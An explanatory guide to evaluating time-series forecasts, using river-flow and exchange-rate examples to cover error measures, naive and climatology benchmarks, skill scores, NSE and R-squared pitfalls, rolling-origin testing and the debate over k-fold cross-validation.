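# Forecasting with time-series models: how to evaluate accuracy and choose a method

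## Forecasts, errors and why time order matters

A time series is a record of one quantity at successive points in time, such as a river's average flow each month or the highest temperature at an airport each day. Time-series forecasting estimates later values of such a record from earlier ones, sometimes with the help of other measurements. Reservoir managers use it to plan water releases, and grid operators use it to schedule power stations. Nobody can check a forecast until its date arrives, so anyone who relies on one needs an estimate of how wrong it is likely to be. Most methods in this field are designed to produce that estimate from existing data.

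For example, a river gauge might have a record of monthly mean flow, in cubic metres per second (m³/s), from January 2006 to December 2025, which gives 240 values. If a forecaster uses all of them, December 2025 is the forecast origin, the last time point whose data the forecast may use. The horizon, written h, is the number of steps from the origin to the month being forecast, so a forecast for March 2026 has h = 3.

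A point forecast is a single number, such as 34 m³/s for March. In *Forecast evaluation for data scientists*, Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir (2022) treat it as one statistic, the mean or the median, of the distribution of possible flows. A probability forecast gives the distribution itself or some part of it, such as a 10 per cent chance that the March flow falls below 15 m³/s.

An accuracy figure is hard to interpret without its horizon, which is how far ahead the forecast looks. The lecture notes *Forecasting and Model Evaluation* compare two methods on monthly counts of international airline passengers from 1949 to 1960. For exponential smoothing, which gives recent values the most weight, the typical error roughly doubled from 20.5 thousand passengers at one month ahead to 39.7 thousand at six months. For ARIMA, which predicts a series from its own past values and past errors, it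 rose only from 17.4 to 21.3 thousand. The gap between the methods therefore grew from 3.1 to 18.4 thousand passengers.

### Measuring the error

The forecast error is the outcome minus the forecast. With T for the origin, y for the outcome and ŷ for the forecast:

e(T+h) = y(T+h) − ŷ(T+h | T)

The bar means "given data up to T". A positive error means that the river ran higher than the forecast. Some writers subtract the other way round. In the textbook chapter *Error measures*, for example, a positive average error means that the forecasts were too high, so it helps to check the convention before interpreting the sign.

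Suppose the forecasts for four months were 40, 45, 40 and 34 m³/s, and the flows turned out to be 42, 55, 38 and 30. The errors are +2, +10, −2 and −4. Four formulas condense them, with n for the number of errors and Σ for their sum:

| Measure | Formula | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Mean error (ME), or bias | (1/n) Σ e | 1.5 m³/s |
| Mean absolute error (MAE) | (1/n) Σ \|e\| | 4.5 m³/s |
| Mean squared error (MSE) | (1/n) Σ e² | 31 (m³/s)² |
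| Root mean squared error (RMSE) | √MSE | 5.6 m³/s |

The mean error, or bias, shows whether forecasts run too low or too high on average. It doesn't measure accuracy, because errors of +10 and −10 average to zero. MAE is the average size of the errors, ignoring their signs. MSE squares each error before averaging, so large errors count for much more. In this example, the single error of 10 makes up 56 per cent of the sum of absolute errors and 81 per cent of the sum of squared errors. RMSE is the square root of MSE, which puts it back in the units of the data.

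### Residuals and in-sample accuracy

Fitting a model means adjusting its parameters to match a stretch of past data. The remaining differences between the data and the model's fitted values are called residuals. The same four formulas work on residuals as on forecast errors, but *Evaluating forecast accuracy*, a set of course slides from the University of New Mexico, describes two differences between them. Residuals come from data that helped to set the parameters, so the fitted values are often not true forecasts. Residuals also cover only one step ahead, whereas a test usually covers several.

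In-sample accuracy is a model's accuracy on the data used to fit it. Out-of-sample accuracy is its accuracy on data used neither to fit nor to choose it. The main reason to distrust in-sample figures is overfitting, which happens when a model matches accidents of the past data that will not recur, making it less accurate on new data. According to the slides, a model with enough parameters can always fit perfectly. A curve with 240 coefficients can pass through all 240 monthly flows and still give an absurd value for the 241st.

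However, in-sample error is sometimes larger than out-of-sample error. The slides report results for four very simple methods fitted to quarterly Australian beer production from 1992 to 2007 and tested on the next ten quarters. The best method, which repeats the figure from the same quarter a year earlier, had an RMSE of 16.8 megalitres in-sample and 14.3 out-of-sample. The other three also had a lower RMSE on the test data. Methods this simple can hardly overfit, and ten quarters can easily be a little less variable than the sixteen years before them. Out-of-sample error therefore can't be calculated by applying a fixed correction to in-sample error.

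Keeping test data out of the choice of model matters as much as keeping them out of the fitting. *Forecasting and Model Evaluation* repeats a list by the statistician Chris Chatfield of unfair ways to improve forecasts. One is to fit several models, pick whichever does best on the test data, and report its accuracy on those same data. To avoid this, forecasters divide a long record into training data for fitting, validation data for choosing among models, and test data reserved for the final estimate of accuracy.

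### Forecasts and hindcasts

A true forecast is made before its outcome occurs. Collecting enough of them can take years, so researchers usually run their models from origins in the past. Beven and Young (2013), in *A guide to good practice in modeling semantics for authors and referees*, call this hindcasting. Under their strict definition, the model gets inputs and outputs only up to the past origin. They remark that most of the "forecasting" in published research is really hindcasting.

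In a looser practice, the researcher hides the river's later flow from the model but supplies the rain measured after the origin. Beven and Young call this an ex-post forecast. An ex-ante forecast uses only data up to the origin, so if it needs future rain, it must use a forecast of that rain.

A little algebra shows why measured rain flatters the model. Write x for the rain that fell, x̂ for the rain forecast available at the origin, and f for the model that turns rain into flow. The error of a real forecast splits into two parts:

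y − f(x̂) = [y − f(x)] + [f(x) − f(x̂)]

The bracket containing y is the model's own error in turning rain into flow, and the other is the error from getting the rain forecast wrong. A hindcast with measured rain contains only the model's own error, y − f(x). The two errors may cancel in a given month, but over many months a poor rain forecast normally increases the total error.

Errors in weather forecasts can add a lot to the error of river forecasts. In *AIFL*, Taccari, Tazi and colleagues (2026) describe a neural network that the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts built to predict daily river flow worldwide up to ten days ahead. They tested it at 2,003 gauges on the years 2021 to 2024, using a score that combines correlation, bias and variability and equals 1 for a perfect match. In the main test, the weather input for every day, even the tenth day ahead, came from a one-day-ahead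 weather forecast, and the median score was 0.663. When they gave the unchanged network weather forecasts with longer leads, the median fell to 0.215 at ten days. On a second score, where always predicting a river's mean flow scores zero, the median was negative at leads beyond five days.

Almost all of the loss was in correlation. The average volume of water stayed about right, but its timing went wrong. Part of the drop may be reversible, since the team had tuned the network only on one-day weather forecasts and expects that training with longer lead times could help. Still, the score of 0.663 depends on always having a weather forecast made one day earlier, which isn't available when predicting river flow ten days ahead. For context, Taccari and colleagues quote a median of 0.70 for the Global Flood Awareness System, an established flood-warning service, but that figure is based on reanalysis,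 a reconstruction of past weather from observations, so the two scores can't be used to rank the systems.

Ex-post runs are useful for diagnosing errors. If a model predicts flows poorly even when given the rain that actually fell, the fault lies in the model or the flow data, and a better rain forecast is unlikely to fix it. Beven and Young accept ex-post runs for this purpose, provided the researcher labels them clearly.

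Even a hindcast that respects the forecast origin can overstate how accurate a model will be in use. In *Can we create a 'race to the top' for weather forecasts*, Aitken, Tippett and colleagues (2026) propose standards for forecasts meant for farmers and warn that weather models can do worse in daily operation than in hindcasts. One possible reason is that hindcasts start from reanalysis, while daily runs can use only the data that have arrived by then. Hindcasts of AI weather models trained on nearly all the available data may also cover years in the training period. Aitken and colleagues count only years after the end of training, or forecasts issued in real time, as fully out-of-sample.

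### How a series depends on time

Several properties set time series apart from data such as a survey of unrelated households.

**Autocorrelation** is correlation between a series and its own earlier values. After a wet month the soil and groundwater are full, so the next month's flow tends to be high as well. With ȳ for the mean of the series, the autocorrelation at a lag of k steps is

r(k) = Σ (y(t) − ȳ)(y(t−k) − ȳ) / Σ (y(t) − ȳ)²

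A value near 1 means that flows k months apart rise and fall together, and a value near 0 means that they have no linear relation.

A **trend** is a lasting rise or fall in the level of a series, such as the decline in summer river flow below a glacier that has lost most of its ice.

**Seasonality** is a pattern that repeats over a fixed period. A mountain river that peaks with the snowmelt every May is seasonal.

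A **structural break** is a sudden change in how the series behaves. For example, a new dam can flatten a river's spring peak from one year to the next.

A series is **stationary** if its statistical properties do not change over time. The Duke University notes *Stationarity and differencing* list the mean, the variance and the autocorrelation among the properties that must stay constant. Hewamalage and colleagues use a stronger definition, which covers the whole joint distribution F of any run of consecutive values. Moving the run along by any number of steps τ must leave the distribution as it was:

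F(y(t+τ), …, y(t+n+τ)) = F(y(t), …, y(t+n)) for every τ and n

Raw monthly flow is not stationary, because May and September have different distributions. Each month's departure from the long-run average for that calendar month may be close to stationary, as long as the climate and the catchment stay the same. Trend, seasonality and structural breaks make a series non-stationary, but a stationary series can still be autocorrelated.

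### Why a random test set misleads

Monthly flows are not independent of one another, and their distribution usually changes over time. They are therefore poorly suited to the usual test in much of machine learning, which is to shuffle the data, fit the model on most of them and test it on the rest. That test is sound when the observations are independent draws from one unchanging distribution.

If someone picks 48 of the 240 months at random as test data, about 64 per cent of them will have both the month before and the month after in the training data. A model that takes the date as an input, such as a smooth curve through time, can then estimate a missing June from May and July, whereas a real forecast for June has to be made before July's value is known.

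A simple case shows the size of the advantage. Suppose each month's departure from its seasonal average equals 0.8 times the previous month's plus an independent random disturbance, and the departures have standard deviation σ. The best forecast one month ahead then has an RMSE of σ√(1 − 0.8²), which is 0.6σ. The RMSE rises to σ√(1 − 0.8¹²), or about 0.97σ, six months ahead. The best estimate of a missing month from both its neighbours has an RMSE of σ√((1 − 0.8²)/(1 + 0.8²)), or about 0.47σ. A random test in which the model can fill gaps from both neighbours would therefore give about half the error of a real six-month forecast.

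Trends, seasonality and structural breaks also cause problems for random splits. When a series has a trend, random test months mostly lie within the range of the training data, while the future may lie outside it. Hewamalage and colleagues show examples of machine-learning models that predict tolerably until a rising series leaves that range, and badly afterwards. They also point out that a random split can put every Sunday of a daily series into the test set, leaving the model no Sundays to learn from. With a structural break such as the new dam, a random split puts months from both sides of the break into the training data, so the model learns from data that a forecaster working before the dam could not have had.

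Bergmeir and colleagues (2018), as summarised by Hewamalage and colleagues, found that random splits can still give valid estimates for purely autoregressive models, which predict each value only from a fixed number of values just before it. The series must be stationary, and the model must capture its dependence well enough to leave no autocorrelation in the errors. Each prediction then depends only on a small window of data, so it matters little whether that window comes from the middle of the record or the end. Hewamalage and colleagues prefer random splits for these models when the series is short, because they waste less data. Many environmental models don't qualify because they use outside predictors such as rain or carry an internal state forward through the whole record.

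Keeping the time order is the safer default, but it doesn't guarantee an accurate estimate of forecast error. If the dam is built after the record ends, no split of the record can show how badly the forecasts will fail.

### The order of the work

Evaluation starts with a benchmark, a forecast so simple that any serious method should beat it. The most common benchmark is the naive forecast, which repeats the last observed value. An RMSE of 5.6 m³/s may be excellent for one river and useless for another, so it can only be judged against a benchmark's RMSE for the same river. Armstrong (2001), in *Evaluating Forecasting Methods*, bases evaluation on comparison with reasonable alternatives and adds that the test should ideally resemble the situation in which people will use the forecasts.

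The forecaster next splits the record in time order, before any fitting, because seeing the test data can influence the choice of model. The test is often repeated from successive origins, a procedure called rolling-origin evaluation. The forecaster then scores the forecasts at the horizons that matter to the user, using a measure chosen in advance. Any comparison of the scores has to allow for luck, because one method can beat another over a few dozen months by chance. It makes sense to choose a method, or a combination of several, only after these steps.

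## Simple forecasts that every method must beat

The five common benchmark forecasts require little more than an average or a subtraction. In the table, the observations run from y(1) to y(T), m is the number of steps in a seasonal cycle (12 for monthly data), and k is the smallest whole number of cycles for which mk is at least the horizon h.

| Benchmark | Forecast for time T+h | River flow in March 2026, forecast from December 2025 |
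|---|---|---|
| Naive | y(T) | The flow in December 2025 |
| Seasonal naive | y(T+h−mk) | The flow in March 2025 |
| Historical mean | (1/T) Σ y(t) | The average of all 240 months |
| Climatology | Average of y(T+h−mk), y(T+h−m(k+1)), … | The average of the 20 Marches on record |
| Drift | y(T) + h (y(T) − y(1))/(T−1) | The flow in December 2025 plus 3/239 of the change since January 2006 |

Hydrologists and meteorologists usually call the naive forecast persistence.

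The historical mean is the best forecast for values that scatter independently around a fixed level, as the textbook chapter *Low-hanging fruit* explains. On a seasonal series it is too low in the high season and too high in the low one. The naive forecast adapts immediately when the level of a series shifts, but it also carries anything unusual about the last month into every later forecast. Drift extends the straight line from the first observation to the last. That can work for a steadily growing series, but the slope depends on only two values, which for the river would come from different months, a January and a December.

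For a strongly seasonal series, the choice is between the seasonal naive forecast and climatology. If every March flow is a fixed March average plus independent random variation with variance σ², forecasting with last March's flow gives an MSE of 2σ², because both years vary. Climatology is much better here, since the average of 20 past Marches gives an MSE of σ²(1 + 1/20), or 1.05σ². The seasonal naive forecast is better when the level or seasonal pattern changes over the years, because climatology then averages in outdated years.

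Climatology can also be a whole distribution. *Distributed Hydrological Modeling in the Feature Space* (2026), which tests neural networks for river forecasting, builds a distribution for each calendar day by pooling data from the 31 days centred on it, across 1992 to 2025. Pooling smooths out chance highs and lows on single dates. The paper uses eleven percentiles of each distribution as a benchmark for probability forecasts.

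These benchmarks are harder to beat than they look. *Low-hanging fruit* cites Morlidge (2014), who found that half of the forecasts at several businesses did not improve on the naive forecast.

### The naive forecast and the random walk

A random walk is a series in which each value equals the previous one plus a random step, ε. The steps are independent, with mean zero and variance σ². After h steps the series has reached

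y(T+h) = y(T) + ε(T+1) + … + ε(T+h)

Any forecast from the data up to T can be written as y(T) + c, where c is some adjustment calculated from those data. Its error is the sum of the h future steps minus c. The future steps are independent of everything known at T and average zero, so the expected squared error is

hσ² + c²

The forecaster cannot change hσ², and c² is smallest when c is zero, so the naive forecast has the lowest possible MSE. Its RMSE is σ√h, which grows with the square root of the horizon.

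Exchange rates come close to this pattern. Duke University's *Simple forecasting models* examines 4,006 daily values of the dollar–euro rate from 1999 to 2014 and finds almost no autocorrelation in the daily changes. The typical daily change was 0.0078, which implies an RMSE of about 0.078 for forecasts 100 trading days ahead. The average change was a tenth of its standard error, so the data did not support adding drift. A plot of the rate might still appear to show a trend, but simulated random walks often show convincing trends by chance. The notes also give an economic reason: if traders could predict the next move, they would already have bid the price up or down by that amount.

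On a random walk, more complex models can at best match the naive forecast. In a simulated random walk, Hewamalage and colleagues measured a one-step RMSE of 0.96 for the naive forecast, 0.98 for a neural network, 1.00 for a support vector machine and 1.01 for a random forest. *Machine Learning and the Random Walk Puzzle* (2026) reports that four machine-learning ensembles, including random forest and XGBoost, were slightly less accurate than the naive forecast for the Canadian–US dollar exchange rate.

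River flow is more predictable than this because it tends to return to its normal level. In the earlier example, 80% of each month's departure from the seasonal average carried over to the next month, on average, and the departures had variance σ². A forecast h months ahead that assumes the latest departure will persist has an MSE of 2σ²(1 − 0.8ʰ). Climatology, which assumes no departure, has an MSE of σ². The persistence forecast is therefore better while 0.8ʰ exceeds 0.5, which is up to three months ahead, and climatology is better from the fourth month on. Someone testing a method at both one and six months ahead needs both benchmarks.

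### The skill score

A skill score expresses a method's error relative to a benchmark's error on the same test data:

skill = 1 − (error of the method) / (error of the benchmark)

A perfect forecast has a skill of 1. A skill of 0 means the method is no better than the benchmark, and a negative skill, which has no lower limit, means it is worse.

Hewamalage and colleagues supply a striking example. Autoformer, a neural network published in 2021 for long-range forecasting, had been tested on daily exchange rates without any comparison to the naive forecast. They reran it under the original set-up. For forecasts reaching 96 trading days ahead, the network's MSE was 0.149 and the naive forecast's was 0.078:

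skill = 1 − 0.149/0.078 ≈ −0.91

So the network's MSE was 91 per cent larger than that of a forecast requiring no computation. At 720 days the skill was almost the same (−0.90). Measured by MAE, the skill at 96 days was −0.45, a smaller gap because MAE does not square the errors. A skill score means little unless its author names both the benchmark and the error measure.

A later network, FiLM, had a published MSE of 0.727 at 720 days, against 0.817 for the naive forecast, a skill of 0.11. Hewamalage and colleagues ran the published code in five trials, each an average over five random starting points, and got MSEs between 1.100 and 1.491, all worse than the naive forecast. They concluded that the published advantage was most likely due to chance.

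Their other re-test shows that a method can look skilful when the benchmark can't represent an obvious feature of the data. Informer, which won an outstanding-paper award at the AAAI artificial-intelligence conference in 2021, was tested on predicting hourly temperatures in an electricity transformer up to 720 hours ahead. These temperatures have daily and yearly cycles, yet the original comparison included only a non-seasonal ARIMA model. Hewamalage and colleagues added a seasonal version that describes the cycles with sine and cosine waves. It reached an MSE of 0.140, against 0.269 for Informer and 0.659 for the non-seasonal ARIMA. Informer's skill was therefore 0.59 against the benchmark in its own paper and −0.92 against the seasonal one. The seasonal model also beat Informer on electricity consumption up to 960 hours ahead, with an MSE of 0.433 against 0.582.

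Both re-tests are now old, and we can learn little from them about the accuracy of current models. In *fev-bench*, Shchur, Ansari and colleagues (2025) compared recent models on 100 forecasting tasks. The best foundation model, Chronos-2, had a skill of 0.355 against the seasonal naive forecast. They measured error with MASE, which divides each error by the typical past error of a naive or seasonal naive forecast.

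To combine the tasks, Shchur and colleagues take the geometric mean of the error ratios and subtract it from 1. If a model has half the benchmark's error on one task and twice its error on another, the geometric mean of ½ and 2 is 1, so the skill is 0. The ordinary average is 1.25, which would give a skill of −0.25. Swapping the model and the benchmark would also give −0.25, so each would look worse than the other.

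### High R-squared values and forecasts that lag behind

Many papers report R-squared, written R², as evidence of accuracy. One common definition is

R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

where ȳ is the mean of the test data. This is a skill score on MSE with that mean as the benchmark, and on a wandering series the mean is a hopeless forecast. Over n steps, the average squared distance of a random walk from its own mean is about nσ²/6. The one-step naive forecast has an MSE of σ², so its R² is roughly 1 − 6/n. With 600 observations that is 0.99, although the forecast contains no information about whether the next step will be up or down. A steady trend inflates R² in the same way, because the series moves far from its mean.

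A model can have a high R² and still be much less accurate than the naive forecast. In *Forecasting Intraday USD/CAD Exchange Rate with News-Derived Monetary-Policy Signals*, Kodeih, Alnaggar and Cevik (2026) report that their best machine-learning model had an R² of 0.915 one hour ahead, compared with 0.9988 for the naive forecast. The unexplained shares are 0.085 and 0.0012, so the model's squared error was about 70 times as large. At 24 hours, the R² values were 0.844 and 0.976, and the model's squared error was more than six times as large.

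Their models did better at predicting whether the rate would rise. At 24 hours they were right 63.2 per cent of the time, against 57.7 per cent for assuming that the latest direction would continue. At one hour they were right 66.1 per cent of the time, against 63.1 per cent for always predicting "no rise". Kodeih and colleagues filled weekend gaps with the last available rate and counted unchanged hours as falls, so some of the small gain at one hour could come from detecting when the market is closed.

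Plots can make a poor forecast look accurate. If a forecaster updates the naive forecast at every step and plots it over the data, the two curves have the same shape, one step apart, so the fit looks nearly perfect at first glance. Hewamalage and colleagues explain that viewers notice the small horizontal distance between the curves, but the forecast error is the vertical distance, which can be large wherever the series rises or falls steeply. A complex model that does little more than copy the last value produces a plot that looks just as good.

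A more revealing plot shows the predicted change, ŷ(t+1) − y(t), against the actual change, y(t+1) − y(t). The naive forecast always predicts zero change. If a model's forecasts merely follow the latest observed values, its predicted changes show no useful relation to the actual ones.

The opposite mistake is to reject a forecast because it looks unrealistic. The naive forecast from a single origin is a flat line, and no exchange rate stays flat for 60 days. Nau explains in *Notes on the random walk model* that the line means later values seem equally likely to be higher or lower, not that the forecaster expects them to stay constant. When Hewamalage and colleagues forecast a simulated random walk 60 steps ahead, the flat line had an RMSE of 3.04, compared with 6.44 for ARIMA and 35.22 for a neural network.

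### The Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency

Hydrologists use the same formula as R² under another name, the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency (NSE). With q for measured flow, q̂ for the model's flow and q̄ for the mean measured flow over the test period,

NSE = 1 − Σ(q − q̂)² / Σ(q − q̄)²

An NSE of 0 means that the model did as well as predicting the mean flow every day. The Kling–Gupta efficiency is a popular alternative that combines correlation, bias and variability. Knoben, Freer and Woods show that predicting the mean flow scores 1 − √2, or about −0.41, on this measure, so a model with a slightly negative score can still improve on the mean by the same measure.

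In a river with a strong seasonal cycle, the mean flow is far too easy a benchmark. It misses the spring snowmelt and the winter low every year, so a model can earn a high NSE just by getting the season right. Schaefli and Gupta (2007), in *Do Nash values have value?*, illustrate this with three Swiss alpine rivers, where they compare a hydrological model with the average flow for each calendar day. Because both NSE values have the same denominator, they are enough to calculate the model's skill against the calendar-day average:

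skill = 1 − (1 − NSE of the model) / (1 − NSE of the calendar-day average)

| River | NSE of the model | NSE of the calendar-day average | Skill calculated from the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rhone | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.65 |
| Lonza | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Drance | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.38 |

On NSE alone the three results look almost equally good. Against the seasonal benchmark, the model adds much less on the Drance than on the other two, and the Lonza overtakes the Rhone. (The paper prints lower skills of 0.55, 0.62 and 0.22, which don't follow from its NSE values but put the rivers in the same order.)

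For rivers that respond mainly to rain, Schaefli and Gupta propose a different benchmark, which is the measured rainfall scaled to the river's average flow, delayed by a day or so and smoothed. They apply it to three cases in which a model had an NSE of 0.87. The model's skill against this benchmark was 0.72 for the Leaf River in Mississippi in 1948, 0.56 for the same river in 1978, and 0.85 for the Rietholzbach in Switzerland.

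The seasonal problem is severe on a minority of rivers. Ruzzante, Knoben and colleagues (2026), in *High Nash–Sutcliffe Efficiencies conceal poor simulations of interannual variance in seasonal regimes*, calculated the NSE of the calendar-day average at 20,338 gauges, predicting each year from all the others. The median was 0.11, so on most rivers the calendar-day average predicts daily flow poorly. But the NSE exceeded 0.5 at 10 per cent of the gauges, and 0.8 on some arctic, alpine and tropical rivers. A model with an NSE of 0.7 would be doing well on the median river but worse than the calendar-day average on those rivers.

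Ruzzante and colleagues then examined 18 hydrological models. All had a higher overall NSE on strongly seasonal rivers, but 16 were worse there at reproducing differences between years, such as an unusually wet summer. Those differences matter most to someone planning for a changing climate, and climatology can't predict them. A model should therefore beat climatology on a seasonal river before anyone trusts it to predict how next year will differ from this one.

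At short horizons the mean is too easy a benchmark even without a seasonal cycle, because flow changes little from one hour to the next. In *Towards Generalized Hydrological Forecasting using Transformer Models for 120-Hour Streamflow Prediction* (2024), which covers 125 stations, persistence had an NSE of 0.9987 at the shortest horizon, higher than any of the trained models, but its score fell steeply as the horizon grew. *Distributed Hydrological Modeling in the Feature Space* notes that persistence has an advantage over its networks because it starts from a known flow, which the networks have to estimate from weather and initial conditions. The comparison is still fair to the user when the river has a working gauge, because the user can read the current flow without a model.

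## Splitting a series into training and test data

The simplest way to test a forecasting method is to set aside the end of the record as a holdout. With 120 months of river flow data and a 12-month horizon, the forecaster fits the method on months 1 to 108, forecasts all of months 109 to 120 from the end of month 108, and compares the forecasts with the measured flows.

This gives one error at each horizon, all from the same year. If that year was unusually dry, the test mainly shows how well the method forecasts a dry year. Leonard Tashman's review *Out-of-sample tests of forecasting accuracy* (2000), as Hewamalage and colleagues summarise it, calls for enough forecasts at every horizon and results that do not depend on one phase of the business cycle. With a single series, a test can meet those conditions only if it uses several forecast origins.

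### Rolling the origin forward

Rolling-origin evaluation repeats the holdout test from successive origins. With a 120-month series, the forecaster might start at month 60, fit the method on months 1 to 60, and record its errors for months 61 to 72. The forecaster then moves the origin forward, adds the months it passed to the training data, and fits and forecasts again. The last possible origin is month 108, because a 12-month forecast needs 12 months of outcomes to check it against. Finally, the forecaster averages the errors separately for each horizon.

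With an expanding window, the training data always begin at month 1, so they grow from 60 months to 108. With a fixed-length window, the oldest month drops out whenever a new one enters, so the method always trains on the same number of months, such as the latest 60.

The better window depends on whether old data still describe the river. Suppose a new water intake lowers the flow by 10 m³/s from month 49, and the method forecasts the mean of its training data. At month 108, an expanding window includes 48 months from before the intake, so the forecast is too high by 10 × 48/108, or 4.4 m³/s. A 60-month window covers months 49 to 108 and avoids this error. If nothing has changed, the shorter window only makes the estimated mean noisier.

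Hewamalage and colleagues recommend expanding rather than sliding windows for short series. They add that the choice hardly matters for exponential smoothing, which gives old observations little weight. A forecaster can also let the window expand until it is long enough and then slide it forward at that length.

With an expanding window, the average error mixes early tests, when the method had little data to learn from, with later ones. *Time-Aware Validation of Machine Learning Fuel Consumption Models* (2026), which uses data from a Canadian coast guard ship, avoids this drawback by leaving out the earliest folds (rounds of fitting and testing) and giving every remaining fold the same 80:20 ratio of training to validation data.

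### A worked example with 120 months

The forecaster must also decide how far to move the origin each time. The table compares three designs for the 120-month record. A path is the set of twelve forecasts made from one origin.

| Design | Origins (month) | Paths | Errors at each horizon | Months tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single holdout | 108 | 1 | 1 | 109–120, once each |
| Rolling yearly | 60, 72, 84, 96, 108 | 5 | 5 | 61–120, once each |
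| Rolling monthly | 60, 61, 62, …, 108 | 49 | 49 | 61–120, up to 12 times each |

A single holdout takes little compute and leaves nearly the full record for training. It can reveal that a method fails badly, but not whether a good result would recur in another year.

Moving the forecast origin forward one year at a time covers five years. However, if month 1 is a January, every origin is a December, so the one-month-ahead forecast is always for January and the five-month-ahead forecast is always for May. On a snowmelt river, May would have large errors at any horizon, so the test can't separate the effect of looking further ahead from that of the season. This doesn't matter to a water manager who makes one forecast each December, because the test matches how the forecast is used.

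Moving the forecast origin forward one month at a time removes the problem, because each horizon then includes every calendar month at least four times. It also gives 49 errors at each horizon instead of five, but those errors overlap. For example, the twelve-month-ahead forecasts made at months 60 and 61 are both affected by any unexpected events from month 62 to month 72.

The random walk shows how much this overlap matters. Suppose its steps are normally distributed and the method is the naive forecast. The 12-month error is the sum of the twelve steps after the origin, so errors from origins k months apart share 12 − k steps. Their correlation is 1 − k/12, and the correlation between their squares is (1 − k/12)². With the sum running over k from 1 to 11, the 49 squared errors determine the MSE about as precisely as this many independent ones:

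49 / (1 + 2 Σ (1 − k/49)(1 − k/12)²) ≈ 6.5

At twelve months ahead, the yearly design already has five independent errors, and moving the origin monthly adds little because the forecast periods overlap. At one month ahead, the errors share no steps, so the monthly design has 49 independent errors, compared with five for the yearly design. Anyone who treats all 49 paths as separate trials will be far too confident about the results at long horizons.

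### Refitting the model or only feeding it new data

When the origin moves, the forecaster can refit the model's parameters, which Tashman called recalibrating, or keep them and only feed in the new observations, which Tashman called updating. Hewamalage and colleagues report that forecasters usually refit exponential smoothing and ARIMA models at every origin, which takes little computing. Forecasters more often update machine-learning models and retrain them only occasionally. In the monthly design above, retraining once a year would mean five fits instead of 49.

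The test should refit the model on the schedule planned for real use. If a water agency will train a neural network once and run it for four years, a test that refits the network every month will probably overstate its accuracy. If the agency will retrain monthly, a test that keeps the parameters fixed will probably understate its accuracy.

### Training, validation and test data

A rolling-origin test estimates the accuracy of a method chosen beforehand. If the forecaster also uses the test to choose among methods, the final estimate needs separate test data. With 120 months, the three-way split could work like this:

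1. Forecast with every candidate from each monthly origin between months 72 and 84. The outcomes, months 73 to 96, are the validation data.
2. Choose the candidate with the lowest validation error.
3. Refit that candidate and forecast from each monthly origin between months 96 and 108. The outcomes, months 97 to 120, are the test data.
4. Report the test error, and don't go back to change the choice.

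This leaves only two years of data for the final test. Nested evaluation uses more of the record. At each test origin, the forecaster repeats the full selection process using only earlier data, then forecasts with the selected method. That method may be exponential smoothing at month 84 and ARIMA at month 96. The resulting error therefore reflects the whole procedure of choosing and fitting a method, which the forecaster will follow in practice.

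### Leaving a gap

Some models need a gap between the training and test data. For example, a regression that predicts flow twelve months ahead directly from the current flow is trained on a table where each row pairs the flow in month t with the flow in month t + 12. If the forecast origin is month 60, the last row with a known outcome is t = 48. If the forecaster builds the whole table first and then cuts it at row 60, rows 49 to 60 include the flows of months 61 to 72, which are in the test period. For a horizon of h and an origin of month T, the training data should include only rows with t + h ≤ T.

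The same problem occurs when the model predicts a total or an average over several months, because the outcome for a row late in the training data can include months from the test period. Predictors calculated from earlier months are harmless in a time-ordered test, even if those months are also in the training data. A forecaster at month 60 already knows the average flow of the past year.

A gap is necessary on both sides of the test data when some training data come after them, as in cross-validation. *Econometrics of Machine Learning Methods in Economic Forecasting* (2023) describes a version that tests one observation at a time. To test month t with a gap of l months, the analyst fits the model on months 1 to t − l − 1 and t + l + 1 to T.

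### Refitting on all the data before use

After the test, the forecaster normally refits the chosen method on all 120 months, since leaving out the last year would discard the most recent information. The refitted model is used for real forecasts, but it has no test score because no outcomes are left to test it on. The test error estimates the error of the whole fitting and forecasting procedure rather than that of one set of fitted parameters.

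That error estimate is often slightly too high if the series is stable, since the final version is trained on more data than the tested ones were. It can be less reliable for neural networks, because retraining from a different random starting point may give noticeably different forecasts. Averaging the forecasts from several runs, both in the test and in use, reduces this problem.

### The dispute over k-fold cross-validation

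Ordinary k-fold cross-validation ignores time order. The analyst shuffles the observations into k equal groups, or folds, often five or ten, then fits the model on all but one and tests it on the one left out. This is repeated k times, so that every observation is in the test set once. In *Explainable AI for Solar PV Power Forecasting*, Khan, Bakht and colleagues (2026) warn that most software for automated model search uses random folds by default, so people can easily apply them to a time series by accident.

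The main defence of the method is the exception mentioned earlier for purely autoregressive models. Bergmeir, Hyndman and Koo (2018), in *A note on the validity of cross-validation*, prove that k-fold is valid for these models if their errors are uncorrelated. An autoregressive model turns the series into a table in which each row holds p consecutive values and the value that followed them:

y(t) = f(y(t−1), …, y(t−p)) + ε(t)

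If the model captures f well, the only part of a test row it can't predict is ε(t), which is uncorrelated with the errors in earlier and later training rows.

Bergmeir and colleagues also simulated three kinds of stationary series, with 1,000 series of 200 values for each kind. One was autoregressive with three lags, one was a moving average of random disturbances, and one was seasonal, modelled on monthly accidental deaths in the United States. They found that k-fold cross-validation estimated the true error better than a holdout at the end of the series, provided the model suited the data.

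An analyst can check that condition by testing the residuals for autocorrelation, usually with the Ljung–Box test. A model with too few lags leaves autocorrelation in the residuals, and the estimated error is then too low. Too many lags affect the validity of the test less. *lassopack* (2019), a paper on regression software, points out that an autoregression with superfluous lags still has uncorrelated errors. In *CVar*, Caceres and Hyndman describe an R function that runs k-fold cross-validation and the Ljung–Box test together.

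The proof does not cover a regression that predicts twelve months ahead, because its errors are correlated even when the model is right. Many of the same disturbances affect forecasts from neighbouring origins. Hansen (2010), in *Multi-Step Forecast Model Selection*, shows that leave-one-out cross-validation, in which each fold is a single observation, gives biased estimates of multi-step error.

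Even one step ahead, Lusompa (2025), in *A Note on the Finite Sample Bias in Time Series Cross-Validation*, argues that uncorrelated errors are not enough. Write μ for the best possible prediction of y, so that y = μ + ε, and μ̃ for the prediction of a model fitted without that observation. The squared test error is then

(y − μ̃)² = ε² + 2(μ − μ̃)ε + (μ − μ̃)²

The last term measures how far the model is from the best prediction, which is what the analyst wants to compare between models. For a fair comparison, the middle term has to average zero. But an unexpected rise in June's flow also raises the flow in July and August, which are in the training data. The fitted coefficients therefore depend partly on June's ε, so μ̃ and ε are generally correlated. The resulting bias can differ between models and change which one appears most accurate.

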